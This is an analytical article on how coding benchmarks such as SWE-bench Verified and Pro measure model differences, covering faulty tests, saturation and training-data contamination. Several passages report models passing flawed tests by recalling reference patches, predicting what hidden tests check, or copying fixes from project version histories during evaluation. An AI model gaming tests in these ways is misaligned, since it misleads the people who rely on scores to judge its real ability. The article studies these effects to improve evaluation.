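OpenAI's annotators expected 196 of the 500 fixes to take less than 15 minutes, 259 (52%) to take between 15 minutes and an hour, and only 45 to take longer, including three that would take more than four hours. The quality review made the benchmark easier as a side effect. About 22% of the 1,699 tasks the annotators examined, or roughly 377, were expected to take more than an hour. OpenAI kept as many of these as it could, but only 45 ended up in the final set.

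The fixes are also small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the reference patches change an average of 5 lines for tasks under 15 minutes, 14 for those up to an hour and 50 for those of one to four hours. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports an average of about 17 lines for its own sample of the benchmark.

The annotators' time estimates may be too low, because they didn't carry out the fixes and assumed an engineer who is able to find the solution. Brand and Denain cite a small trial in which engineers needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four tasks in the shortest category, "under 15 minutes". Four tasks are too few to correct the estimates, but they suggest that tasks in this category often take longer when the engineer has to work out the problem first.

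### Which tasks separate the models?

If easy tasks hide differences in ability, models should be further apart on the longer tasks. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that tests models, allows a check because it breaks down the results by estimated time. All the models below used the same simple harness. (Vals AI's counts for the first two categories differ from OpenAI's by two tasks, and the table omits the three longest tasks.)

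| Model | Under 15 min (194 tasks) | 15 min to 1 h (261) | 1 to 4 h (42) | All 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 48% | 14% | 54.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 75% | 43% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 78% | 43% | 78.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 88% | 74% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 95% | 98% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 97% | 90% | 97.0% |

Opus 4.8 beats Opus 4.6 by 3 points on the shortest tasks, 13 on the middle group and 31 on tasks of one to four hours. Only about six of the 52 additional tasks it solves are in the shortest group, which makes up 39% of the benchmark.

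But easy problems are a poor explanation for February's tie between Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two models also score the same on the one-to-four-hour tasks, where both fail more than half the time. There are only 42 of those tasks, so a 20-point difference could have gone unnoticed, but the models are also within a point of each other on the 731 tasks of SWE-bench Pro, at 53.4% and 54.2%.

Easy problems are a much better explanation for the scores in September, when nine models had reached 93% or more. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 solve nearly everything in every column, and the 8-point difference on tasks of one to four hours is three tasks. Vals AI considers the benchmark saturated, so it has stopped running it on new models.

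*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked at individual tasks instead of time categories, using the published results of 134 systems from 2023 to 2025. The ten best systems all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all failed the same 51. Only the other 164 tasks (33%) could separate any of these ten, whereas 94% of the tasks separated at least some of the 134 systems. The top two systems solved 396 tasks each and differed on only 36.

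Human time estimates fit this pattern. Annotators had put 49% of the 285 shared successes in the shortest time category, compared with 14% of the 51 shared failures. Liu and colleagues also fitted an item response model and found that the benchmark gives 2.3 times as much information about a median system as about one in the top ten.

### The same lead at two levels of difficulty

Log-odds let readers compare score gaps across benchmarks of different difficulty. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, against Opus 4.6 on five coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Multilingual covers nine programming languages, and SWE-bench Multimodal adds images such as screenshots to the issue descriptions.

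| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Gap (points) | Gap (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 | 1.30 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 | 1.12 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 59.0% | 27.1% | 31.9 | 1.35 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 82.0% | 65.4% | 16.6 | 0.88 |

Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 is nearly twice as large on Pro as on Verified in percentage points, but slightly smaller in log-odds. Adding the 1.12-unit lead on Pro to Opus 4.6's log-odds on Verified predicts a score of 92.8% for Mythos Preview, close to the actual 93.9%. A constant advantage on problems of different difficulty is enough to explain both gaps, so the larger percentage-point lead on Pro doesn't necessarily mean that the advantage grows on harder work.

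The conversion doesn't remove noise. The standard error of a score's log-odds is approximately

$$\text{SE}_{\text{log-odds}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,s(1-s)}}$$

where s is the score and n the number of problems, so the error grows as the score approaches 100%. Treating the two scores as independent, the standard error of the gap is about 0.22 on Verified and 0.12 on Pro. The difference between 1.30 and 1.12 is well within that uncertainty. The Multilingual gap is about two standard errors below the one on Verified, so the advantage may not be the same on every kind of coding.

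When scores are near 100%, SWE-bench Verified is too noisy to distinguish a substantial advantage from none. In Vals AI's results, Opus 5 scores 97.0% and Fable 5 scores 95.0%. That gap is 0.53 log-odds units, equivalent to 63% against 50% on a harder benchmark, where it would look like a clear win. But the standard error of the gap is 0.33 log-odds units, so there may be no real difference between the models.

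### Where the single scale fails

One ability number per model is a reasonable first approximation. Ge and colleagues paired successes with failures from the SWE-bench Verified results and checked whether a Rasch model, which gives each agent one ability and each task one difficulty, had assigned the success a higher probability. It had in 94.5% of pairs, compared with 71.8% for a method that used only each agent's average score. The 94.5% is an upper bound because they had fitted the Rasch model to all the tasks, including those in the check.

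Converting total scores to log-odds also introduces an error, because the formula applies to single problems, while a benchmark score averages over many. In the invented test above, the models' true abilities differ by 1 unit, but their total scores of 91.8% and 93.8% differ by only 0.30 in log-odds. The gap shrinks because both models do almost equally well on the very easy and very hard problems. The 1.30 and 1.12 figures for Mythos Preview therefore probably understate its advantage on a typical task, and by different amounts if difficulty is more spread out on one benchmark than on the other.

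Tasks that no sound solution can pass distort the conversion further because they lower the real ceiling below 100%. If 3% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified were impossible, Mythos Preview would have solved 96.8% of the possible ones and Opus 4.6 83.3%. The gap would then be 1.8 units instead of 1.3. When a score is close to the ceiling, a small change in the assumed ceiling can change the estimated gap a lot.

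The Rasch model also assumes that all problems are equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses a model that drops this assumption by giving each problem a discrimination a:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

A one-unit advantage in ability now adds *a* units to the log-odds of success. If *a* is low, the chance of success rises slowly with ability, and even some strong models fail. Liu and colleagues estimated an average discrimination of 1.82 for the 164 tasks that still separate their top ten systems, and 2.52 for the tasks that don't, which are excellent for distinguishing a 2023 system from a 2025 one. A task's overall discrimination can therefore be a misleading guide to how well it separates two top models.

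Contamination also violates the model's assumptions, because a task that one system has memorized is easy for that system but may still be hard for the other. OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified in February partly for this reason. To check its own comparison, Anthropic had a Claude model look for signs that patches had been copied from the reference patches. Removing the suspicious problems, which made up 8–15% of each benchmark, narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Most of the lead remained, but Anthropic acknowledges that its detectors are imperfect and that Mythos Preview may have memorized some of the harder problems.

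Finally, models with different strengths can get similar total scores. Vals AI gives Claude Sonnet 5 a total of 79.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 80.0%, practically a tie. But Sonnet 5 solves 76% of the tasks that take one to four hours and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 52%, while Gemini leads by 90% to 84% on the shortest tasks. If ability were a single scale, the model that is better at long tasks should be better at short ones too. Some of this contrast may be luck, since it is one of the most striking among 88 entries and the longer category has just 42 tasks. If it is real, the models differ in a way that matters to anyone choosing between them, a difference that their totals don't reflect even though neither is near the ceiling.

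## What do faulty tests do to the top scores?

Tests that reject correct solutions can limit even a good programmer to a score well below 100%. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro in 2026 and found faults in a large share of the tasks on both. But the best models score higher than the number of sound tasks seems to allow. Either many of the faults are less serious than they look, or the models passed the faulty tasks by some means other than good programming.

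### How grading errors shrink a gap

Suppose the tests reject a share r of correct solutions and accept a share w of wrong ones. A model that really solves a share q of the tasks then gets a score of

$$s = q(1-r) + (1-q)w = w + q(1-r-w)$$

A perfect model (q = 1) scores 1 − r, and a model that solves nothing scores w. The measured gap between any two models is the true gap multiplied by 1 − r − w.

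According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, the company Datacurve picked 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. The tests rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a perfect model would score 76%, and a true gap of 10 points would show up as 6.8. Detecting that gap would take about twice as many tasks as it would with perfect grading. These estimates are rough, because the sample was small and the judge can make mistakes too. But Datacurve found error rates of only 1.1% and 0.3% with the same procedure on a newer benchmark, DeepSWE, so faults on this scale are avoidable.

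The formula holds only if the tests affect every model's solutions alike, which they don't if one model has learned what the hidden tests require.

### The 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified

In OpenAI's 2024 review, developers rated each candidate task from 0 to 3 for how unclear its description was, and again for how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or more excluded a task, but tasks with a rating of 1, for minor problems, could stay. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the candidates, either under this rule or because the developers flagged other major problems. Epoch AI later estimated the finished benchmark's error rate at 5–10%.

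By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It had at least six experienced engineers independently review each of the 138 tasks that o3, one of its older reasoning models, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Another team rechecked any problem the engineers reported.

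They found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many working solutions. In 26, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't mention. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

One task with overly strict tests comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, the labels programmers add to show what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix included a new function named `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but that name isn't in the task description. If a model puts the same logic in a function with a different name, the import fails and the test file crashes before checking anything.

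In a task from SymPy, the algebra library, the tests cover more than the description does. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a given number a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it missed the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The developers fixed this in a change that also resolved two other reports and made the function work for values of p that aren't prime. The benchmark took the task's description from the one report and its tests from the whole change. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the requested repair correctly but failed the tests for the other two reports.

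If all 82 tasks are impossible for a model that works only from the description and the code, 418 of the 500 remain, and the maximum score is 83.6%. February's tie then looks like a ceiling effect, because the four models in Google DeepMind's table scored between 79.6% and 80.8%, which would be 95–97% of the remaining tasks. A perfect model could beat Opus 4.6 by only 2.8 points, rather than the almost 20 that a reader would assume.

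The count of 82 leaves out the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit. o3 solved those consistently, so few of them can have tests that reject every reasonable solution. But their tests could easily accept bad solutions, and an audit that starts from a model's failures is poorly suited to finding such tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something those files don't cover. In the paper's example, also from SymPy, only the reference patch raises an error message correctly, but other patches also pass the tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), software maintainers reviewed patches that had passed and would have rejected many of them. That is a stricter standard than correctness,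 and METR notes that the models got one attempt, while human developers can usually revise their work after feedback.

### How did models score above the maximum?

In April, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. On Hacker News, a co-creator of the benchmark said it was saturated at that score, and a commenter asked how the result was possible when there were more faulty tasks than tasks the model failed. Later models have scored higher. Only 418 tasks are not faulty, so a model that solves more than 418 must have passed at least as many faulty tasks as its total exceeds 418.

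| Model | Score | Tasks solved | Faulty tasks solved (minimum) | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 443 | 25 | 30% |
| Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 470 | 52 | 63% |
| Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 478 | 60 | 73% |
| Opus 5 | 97.0% | 485 | 67 | 82% |

(The Opus 5 score comes from Vals AI and the others from Anthropic. Anthropic's scores are averages over several runs, so the task counts are rounded.)

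Recall is the explanation with the most direct evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks, from the web framework Django, use a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned a parameter of that name, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and predicted that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django 4.1 did add the parameter, and OpenAI concluded that the model's information came from the release notes. GPT-5.2 didn't need to recall the reference patch, because the release notes included the parameter name missing from the description. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 and two competitors' models for memorized patches, all three reproduced details of some.

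Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score. It solved 80.0% of the benchmark, or 400 tasks. If the 31 were all among the 82 faulty ones and it failed the other 51, it solved 369 of the 418 sound tasks, or 88%. An equally skilled model without that knowledge would have scored 73.8%. A model that solved 400 sound tasks and no faulty ones would have tied with GPT-5.2 despite being clearly better at tasks with fair tests. GPT-5.2 would still have had about 49 sound tasks left to solve, which weakens the case that February's tie was a ceiling effect.

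A capable model gains the most from remembering answers on faulty tasks, because it can already solve most of the sound ones. If it solves a sound task in 95% of attempts, remembering the answer can add at most 5 percentage points to its success rate. If the tests require a name that nobody could work out, remembering it can raise the success rate from zero to nearly 100%. As models improve, a larger share of the benefit of having seen a benchmark therefore comes from its faulty tasks.

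Anthropic found a similar case in Mythos Preview. The model worked out and tested its own solution to a problem, then seemed to recall the reference patch and wrote exactly the same helper functions. Mythos Preview kept most of its lead over Opus 4.6 after Anthropic filtered out suspicious tasks, but that doesn't show how it passed at least 52 faulty ones. The filter removed between 40 and 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, so it may have removed all 52. Finding out would require knowing how many of the removed tasks are also on OpenAI's list.

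Models may also guess what the tests require. OpenAI acknowledges that some might create `get_annotation` on their own. It is a natural name for a function that reads annotations, and it follows the same pattern as `get_visibility`, which the tests import from the same file. Developers who join a project are expected to pick up such conventions, so part of the higher score may reflect a real skill, though a narrower one than the benchmark is supposed to measure.

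Some tests check details that a model could not guess. In one task from the original SWE-bench, a user reported that a setting in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, had no effect, and asked whether they were missing something. The test required the code to warn that the setting was deprecated, in the exact words the developers had chosen while discussing their fix. A model that passes such a test has almost certainly seen that wording before.

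Other faults make a task harder without making it impossible. OpenAI describes the 82 tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and o3 may have solved some of them in a few of its 64 attempts, since the audit included every task it didn't solve consistently. The SymPy task is a plausible example. A thorough model might check `nthroot_mod` against a direct search over small numbers, find that the function also fails when p isn't prime, and fix that too. It would then pass tests that a model doing only what the user asked would fail.

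We can't determine from the scores alone how much each explanation contributes. But if Opus 5 passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks, 83.6% was never a firm limit. Epoch AI's lower estimate of the error rate implies a maximum of 90–95%, which is consistent with Mythos Preview's score but not with Opus 5's 97.0%. Models can probably pass many of the 82 tasks through careful work and good guesses, and others through recall, though nobody has measured how many. Recall may also have become easier since February, because OpenAI's published audit includes the function name missing from the pylint task, and later models could have learned it from there.

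When comparing models, the number of faulty tasks matters more than the cause. Mythos 5 leads Mythos Preview by 1.6 points, or eight tasks. The benchmark has 82 faulty tasks, so they could account for the entire lead.

### The replacement had faults too

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, urged readers not to switch. Its author had audited 100 random tasks with Claude's help, and the most common problem was tests that barely checked the required functionality. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, required letting users register with an invitation and no email address. Both tests supplied an email address, so a patch could pass without adding the feature.

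Another task in that audit has tests that require a wrong answer. Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, had an "is not one of" operator that mistakenly worked the same way as "is one of". The project later fixed this, but the benchmark kept the old tests. They check whether 3 is absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, and pass only if the answer is "false". A model that implements the operator correctly fails, while one that has memorized the original faulty code could pass.

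OpenAI published its own audit of Pro on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. By then, the top score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI says an automated filter checked the descriptions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents then investigated each task several times, with access to the project's code so that they could run tests and see whether nearby code cleared up an ambiguity. A researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task, forming a view before consulting the automated analysis.

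The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks (27.4%) broken, and the engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. The faults included overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions and tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The two sets of results differed most on this last fault, which was the main one in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agent-assisted review and 9.4% according to the engineers. Only flagged tasks got a full review, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher.

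Tasks whose tests check too little don't lower the maximum score, because a good solution still passes. If 30% of the tasks are broken, leaving these out of that 30% raises the maximum from 70% to about 75–77%, close to the figure implied by Datacurve's audit.

| Estimate | Share that rejects correct solutions | Implied maximum |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agent-assisted review | 23.3% of tasks | 76.7% |
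| OpenAI, engineers | 24.7% of tasks | 75.3% |
| Datacurve | 24% of correct patches | 76% |
| A commenter's audit of the full set, on LessWrong | 15–24% of tasks | 76–85% |

Anthropic reports 80.3% for Mythos 5, which is above the first three estimates and within the fourth. If OpenAI's counts are right, the model passed at least 26 to 36 tasks with faults that should have made it fail. Datacurve's rates cannot apply to Mythos 5, because the formula above would then require the model to have solved 106% of the tasks. The tests must have rejected fewer of its correct solutions than that audit suggests, or accepted more of its wrong ones.

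The explanations for Verified also apply to Pro, although OpenAI found signs of remembered patches much less often there. Tests that accept incomplete fixes can raise an imperfect model's score towards the maximum of 75–77%, but not past it. Some models also found answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because models copied fixes from the projects' version histories.

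OpenAI retracted its recommendation of Pro and called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. It traced many of the faults to the use of real project histories. Developers on those projects write tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the model isn't shown, so the tests are poorly suited to judging other solutions. OpenAI has a competitive interest in the result, since its GPT-5.5 trailed Fable 5 on Pro by 21.4 points in June, but the LessWrong author and Datacurve had reported serious faults before OpenAI did.

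Faulty tasks are unlikely to explain that 21.4-point lead. It amounts to 156 tasks, and by OpenAI's counts only about 170 to 180 tasks have tests that reject correct solutions. Fable 5 would have had to pass nearly all of them and GPT-5.5 nearly none. In February, the scores on Pro spanned 2.6 points, or 19 tasks. A modest difference in what the models remembered or guessed could have produced a gap of that size, or hidden a real difference in ability.

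## How does training on test problems change scores and gaps?

Contamination raises scores, but it can hide a real difference between two models, exaggerate it, or create an apparent one where none exists, depending mainly on how much each model has memorized.

### How test problems reach a model

Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, describe three routes for leakage, the simplest of which is direct copying. They searched GitHub for the text of each HumanEval problem and found every one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Labs collect training code from GitHub, including these copies unless they filter them out, and filters that look for matching text work poorly on code. Renaming a variable changes the text but not what the program does. Two problems can also differ by one word and need completely different programs, as with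 "return true if string is float" and "return true if string is verb".

The crowdworkers who wrote MBPP could use internet sources, so some of its problems were online before the benchmark existed. Dai and colleagues found many of them on tutorial sites such as GeeksforGeeks, and a leakage-detection tool flagged 65.4% of the test problems.

Providers of commercial models may also train on the benchmark prompts that outsiders send when evaluating those models. Matton and colleagues gave one commercial system shortened HumanEval prompts that no longer fully specified the task, and its output still matched the benchmark's own solution exactly.

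Test problems can also enter training through synthetic data, meaning problems and solutions that a language model wrote. One popular set, evol-instruct, has about 110,000 examples, and many of them ask for the same thing as a HumanEval problem. Matton and colleagues added it to the data for fine-tuning (a late, shorter stage of training) Cohere's Command R model, and the HumanEval score rose by 9% and the MBPP score by 2%. The score didn't change on LBPP, a set of 161 new problems that they paid people with competitive programming experience to write. LBPP is harder and leaves more room for improvement, so a large general gain in programming skill should have shown up there. A gain of a few points could have gone unnoticed on so few problems. The overlap with HumanEval may be accidental, because there are only so many short, self-contained exercises and a large enough set of invented ones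 may include most of them.

A lab can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on it. Labs save many versions of a model during training, and a lab that picks the one with the best benchmark score is partly selecting for luck. Suppose ten versions are equally good and their scores on SWE-bench Verified vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the typical run-to-run figure from Bjarnason and colleagues. The best of the ten will score about 2.3 points above the average. Matton and colleagues compare this to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that worked. Filtering the training data can't prevent this kind of selection. But if every lab selects versions this way, all the scores rise by similar amounts and the gaps hardly change.

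### When does recall narrow a gap?

Suppose a model could work out a share a of the problems and can recall the answers to a share c. If it is equally likely to recall the answers to problems it could solve anyway and to those it couldn't, it fails a share (1 − a)(1 − c) of the problems. Its score is therefore

$$s = 1 - (1-a)(1-c) = a + c(1-a)$$

If two models both recall a share c of the answers, the gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by 1 − c. The table gives an example in which the true rates are 80% and 60% and a model with access to the answers recalls half of them.

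| Who recalls half the answers | Stronger model scores | Weaker model scores | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| Both | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| Only the weaker model | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Only the stronger model | 90% | 60% | 30 |

When both models recall the same solutions, the gap between their scores halves but can't reverse, and the stronger model still fails half as often as the weaker one. Detecting the smaller gap takes about 200 problems instead of about 80, by Miller's formula with one attempt per problem and without pairing the models' results by problem.

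A false tie requires the weaker model to recall more answers than the stronger one. A model with a true solve rate of a must recall a share (s − a)/(1 − a) of the answers to reach a rival's score of s. For example, a model that could solve 75% of SWE-bench Verified without recall would need to recall 23% of the answers to match the 80.8% that Opus 4.6 scored in February, if Opus 4.6 recalled nothing. Only about 29 of the recalled answers would raise the model's score, because the rest would be to problems it could solve anyway.

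Without the assumption about which answers a model recalls, we know only that the score lies between the larger of a and c and their sum, capped at 100%. For a = 60% and c = 50%, the range is 60% to 100%. Recall adds little if the easiest exercises also have the most copies online. It adds much more on faulty tasks, as it seems to have done for some of the 31 that GPT-5.2 solved.

### Searching the training data for solutions

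Most labs don't publish their training data, but some developers of open models do. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (Riddell, Ni and Cohan, 2024) searched two public training sets for the reference solutions to HumanEval and MBPP. One was the Pile, a mixture of text and code used to train two of the model families in the study, Pythia and CodeGen-NL. The other was the Stack, a collection of open-source code used to train StarCoderBase.

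They first compared each solution with every stretch of training code of the same length, using edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They kept the 500 closest matches for each problem and ran them through Dolos, a plagiarism detector for student programs. Dolos converts code into a syntax tree, which represents the program's structure and ignores spacing and variable names. Each match got two similarity scores from 0 to 100, and they used the higher one.

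Comparing text and comparing program structure catch different copies. One MBPP solution appeared in the Stack as a block of comments, which scored 91 on text and 0 on structure because comments aren't part of the program. Another appeared with different names, scoring 79 on text and 93 on structure.

Riddell and colleagues counted a solution as seen if its best match scored 100.

| Benchmark | Solutions found in the Pile | Solutions found in the Stack |
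|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (164 problems) | 12.2% | 18.9% |
| MBPP (500 test problems) | 3.6% | 20.8% |

The copies in the Stack had survived a text-matching filter for both benchmarks.

Models did much better on problems with close matches. StarCoderBase solved 72% of the tenth of MBPP problems with the closest matches and 22% of the tenth with the most distant ones. For Pythia the figures were 40% and 8%. (The paper's main table prints the difference for Pythia as 42 points, but it is 32, as the appendix has it.)

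Riddell and colleagues then removed the problems with close matches and recalculated the scores.

| Benchmark | Model | All problems | Without matches of 100 | Without matches above 90 | Without matches above 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | StarCoderBase 15.5B | 41.6% | 33.8% | 32.5% | 29.7% |
| MBPP | CodeGen-NL 16B | 19.6% | 18.4% | 17.4% | 16.5% |
| MBPP | Pythia 12B | 17.8% | 17.0% | 16.6% | 15.8% |
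| HumanEval | StarCoderBase 15.5B | 30.5% | 22.6% | 15.2% | 20.0% |
| HumanEval | CodeGen-NL 16B | 14.6% | 8.3% | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| HumanEval | Pythia 12B | 9.8% | 4.2% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

(15.5B means 15.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.)

On MBPP, StarCoderBase's lead over Pythia fell from 23.8 points to 13.9 with the strictest filter. StarCoderBase was the stronger model, but it had also been trained on more of the answers, which widened its lead. The order of the three models stayed the same throughout.

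These figures have two weaknesses. Each model was scored only on problems not found in its own training data, so the scores cover different sets of problems. The removed problems may also have been easier than the rest. On HumanEval they clearly were, since one asks for a function that adds two numbers. CodeGen-NL solved 60% of the 20 HumanEval problems found in the Pile and 8.3% of the others, so it's hard to know how much of that difference comes from recall.

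On MBPP, however, we can compare two models on the same problems. The Stack contained solutions to 104 of them, and only two of these solutions were also in the Pile. We can calculate CodeGen-NL's figures on the other 396 problems from its totals.

| MBPP problems | StarCoderBase | CodeGen-NL | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 with solutions in the Stack | 71.2% | 11.5% | 59.7 |
| Other 396 | 33.8% | 21.7% | 12.1 |
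| All 500 | 41.6% | 19.6% | 22.0 |

CodeGen-NL did worse on the 104 problems than on the rest, so they weren't easy. StarCoderBase did more than twice as well on them as on the rest, which is strong evidence of recall. Its overall lead shrinks by nearly half on the other 396 problems. If it would otherwise have solved 33.8% of the 104, the formula implies that it recalled the answers to 56% of them, or about 12% of the whole benchmark.

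The count of seen solutions is uncertain. Dolos gave a perfect similarity score to some very short programs that do different things. For example, it matched a function that finds a number's last digit with one that doubles its input, since each is a single arithmetic operation. But Riddell and colleagues looked for only one solution per problem and searched only part of each training set, so they must have missed some copies.

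A model can fail a problem even when its training data contains the solution. One MBPP problem asks for the sum n + (n − 2) + (n − 4) + .... The Stack contains at least ten matches for the reference solution, including one with the same function name, yet StarCoderBase wrote a loop that added every number below n. It may never have learned to connect the code with that description. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Contamination Means Overestimation?* with StarCoder and a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They compared items from the models' training data with altered versions of the same items. In code generation, the models scored 5.6% to 21.8% higher on the originals, but only if the description and the solution had appeared together in training. Seeing just one of them, or both in separate places, made no significant difference. The scores measured how closely the output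 resembled the reference code, not whether it passed tests, so these percentages don't translate into pass@1. Still, the results suggest that copies of a whole benchmark inflate scores more than stray copies of its solutions.

### Planting test problems on purpose

Searching training data for test problems can't fully separate recall from difficulty, so some researchers add test problems to the training data and compare the resulting model with a clean one. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, did this with HumanEval and two sizes of CodeLlama, Meta's open coding model. They trained the models either on the test set or on versions that a language model had disguised by changing the coding style, names and implementation or by translating the programs into other languages.

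| Extra training data | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 36.0% | 3.1 |
| Solutions translated into C | 45.7% | 48.2% | 2.5 |
| Solutions in five other languages | 59.8% | 67.1% | 7.3 |
| Reworded Python versions | 67.7% | 81.1% | 13.4 |
| The test set itself | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Training on the reworded versions widened the gap between the two models from five problems to 22, while training on the original test set removed it. By the formula, the smaller model's gain from the reworded versions was equivalent to recalling 52% of the answers, and the larger model's to recalling 70%. The larger model also overtook GPT-4, a stronger model, which scored 67.0%. Training on test problems can therefore let a weaker model tie with or beat a stronger one, and text-matching filters would not have caught the reworded versions.

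Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* when they varied the number of copies. They trained four models from scratch and inserted questions from seven benchmarks at random points in the training data. The benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and common sense, and none tests coding.

| Copies of each question | 124M model | 350M model | 774M model | 1.6B model | Range (points) |
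|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.2% | 44.7% | 49.2% | 52.1% | 9.9 |
| 4 | 48.1% | 55.7% | 64.8% | 67.6% | 19.5 |
| 12 | 56.9% | 69.9% | 81.3% | 82.3% | 25.4 |
| 32 | 80.7% | 89.2% | 93.0% | 91.9% | 12.3 |
| 144 | 96.5% | 95.5% | 96.1% | 95.4% | 1.1 |

(M stands for million parameters.)

With a few copies, the larger models memorize more, so contamination exaggerates their lead. At 12 copies, the formula gives a recall share of 25% for the smallest model and 63% for the largest. At 144 copies, every model has memorized nearly everything, the scores converge, and the smallest model scores highest. Exposure to the same leaked data therefore doesn't necessarily make scores similar, and in these experiments it did so only once the models had memorized almost the whole test.

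Answering a coding problem from memory requires recalling a whole program, which is far more than a multiple-choice question requires. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) studied contamination with MATH, a set of 5,000 competition mathematics problems that also require long answers. The researchers trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on data containing up to 3,162 copies of MATH. Up to about ten copies had almost no effect on scores, but at around 100 copies scores rose sharply towards the maximum. The models had memorized text without learning any mathematics, and in tests with up to 316 copies, their scores fell to practically zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

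Long solutions are harder to recite because one wrong word can derail the rest. If a model had a constant 99% chance of reproducing each token, it would complete a 54-token solution, HumanEval's average length, 58% of the time, and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. Real models don't have a constant chance. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the error (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token) at position t is roughly

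$$\mathcal{L}_t = E + A\,t^{-\alpha}$$

The constants E, A and α depend on the model and the number of copies. If E is well above zero, the chance of completing the solution shrinks exponentially with its length. With many copies, E is close to zero and α exceeds 1, so the model gives each successive token a higher probability, and extra length barely reduces the chance of completing the solution.

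Random sampling disrupts this kind of recall. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models trained on ten copies or fewer. For the largest model trained on 316 copies, it lowered accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. HumanEval's short functions should therefore be easier to reproduce from memory than a repository repair.

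### Do models forget the test?

Models train on a lot of other text after they see a test problem, and this can erase the advantage of having seen it. Bordt and colleagues tested this on a model with 124M parameters. They measured its training text in units of about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount the Chinchilla rule recommends, and inserted test questions during the second unit. After five more units of new text, the model did no better on those questions than on ones it hadn't seen, even when it had seen them 144 times.

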